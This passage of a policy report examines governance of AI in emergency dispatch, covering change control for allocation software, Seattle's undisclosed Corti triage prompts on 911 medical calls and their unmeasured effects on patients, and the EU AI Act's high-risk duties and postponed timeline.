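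Only the people named in the statement of intent, such as the medical director, should be able to change the objective function. The supplier can propose changes but should not be able to install them alone. Each version needs a number, a date, a reason and a name, and each logged dispatch should carry the version number. English experience also suggests that a manager whose performance depends on the punctuality figure should not be the only person to approve a change in how the software counts punctuality.

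### Seattle's undisclosed prompts

The Seattle Fire Department put AI into service on live medical calls without most of this. Software from the Danish company Corti analyses every 911 medical call, and since December 2023 it has displayed a prompt when a call seems suitable for a nurse line (Beekman, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, June 2026). The city's ambulance contractor runs the line from Texas, and its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual consultation, book a car to a clinic or order an ambulance. Although the software doesn't allocate vehicles, its prompts therefore influence who gets an ambulance straight away. A dispatcher makes every decision and faces no penalty for ignoring the prompts.

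Corti's publicity credited the software with a 50% rise in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later corrected this to 32%. Neither number measures whether the right callers went there. The department's medical director had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with each other, but acknowledged in 2025 that they hadn't. He still considered the system validated and wanted to extend it to more serious calls.

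The city doesn't record how long diverted callers wait for an ambulance, the outcome that matters most to them. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, reports that in 2022 the department exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from its time standards and from tracking. That year, according to a lawsuit that the contractor has since settled, a 71-year-old woman, Pamela Hogan, waited more than ten hours for one of these ambulances and later died without receiving care. The AI played no part in her case because the live prompts had not yet begun. But the prompts now steer callers toward the nurse line, where the city could not detect another wait like hers.

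When the department confirmed the undisclosed monitoring in May 2026, it had no measure of whether patients were better or worse off, and nobody had assessed the software under the city's surveillance ordinance. The city technology officer who warned of bias in 2019 had also recommended that the department plan to share details with the public, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). That recommendation apparently had almost no effect. In September the fire chief told a council committee that dispatchers remained in control, and officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating the software. The committee's chair wants the city to track nurse-ordered ambulances, but the contractor would have to agree because it signed a new five-year contract last year.

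The same department has handled a less consequential tool more openly. For a trial of Corti software that helps crews write their notes, the city published the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026). Crews tell patients about the software where they can, and don't use it if the patient objects. Dispatchers can hardly stop to discuss software with a caller who has chest pain, so the equivalent for dispatch would be a public notice with regular figures on how many prompts appeared, how often dispatchers followed them, how many diverted patients needed an ambulance after all, and how long those patients waited. The second figure would help to show whether dispatchers exercise their judgement, as the chief says they do.

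### Duties under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, much of this will become a legal duty. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including evaluating and classifying emergency calls, setting priorities among them, dispatching police, fire or medical services, and triaging emergency patients. The list would therefore cover a tool like Seattle's, even though it never picks a vehicle. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

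A very simple allocator may fall outside it too. The Act defines AI by its capacity to infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The closest-idle rule is probably not AI in this sense, a learned policy clearly is, and lawyers could argue about an optimiser with a hand-written formula. The Act also exempts listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence decisions. Software whose whole purpose is to change where a call goes is unlikely to qualify.

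The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For systems in Annex III, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October. The Act's original wording gave systems already in use by public authorities until August 2030.

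From December 2027 the supplier must manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy, build in automatic logging and design it so that people can oversee it. Oversight in the Act's sense includes being able to disregard or stop the system and staying aware of automation bias. The service that uses it has duties of its own:

- It must give oversight to people with the training, competence and authority to do it.
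- It must monitor the system, and suspend use and inform the supplier if it finds a serious risk.
- It must keep the logs for at least six months.
- It must tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.
- A public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

Six months of logs, a legal minimum, is too short for the review described above, because a small district may have only a handful of hard cases in that time.

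Since August 2026, callers have had to be told when they are talking to an automated voice agent, unless it is obvious. That rule doesn't cover software that analyses a conversation between two people. Until the high-risk rules apply, a European dispatch centre could therefore use prompts like Seattle's without giving notice under this Act, though data-protection law may still require it.

Buyers who want to prepare early have little official detail to work from. Suppliers can show compliance by following harmonised European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's timeline lists one standard, on how suppliers manage quality, as published by October 2026 and the rest as still in development. Until the rest appear, a service can write the duties into its purchase contract, including access to the logs, advance notice of every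 update and the right to refuse an update.
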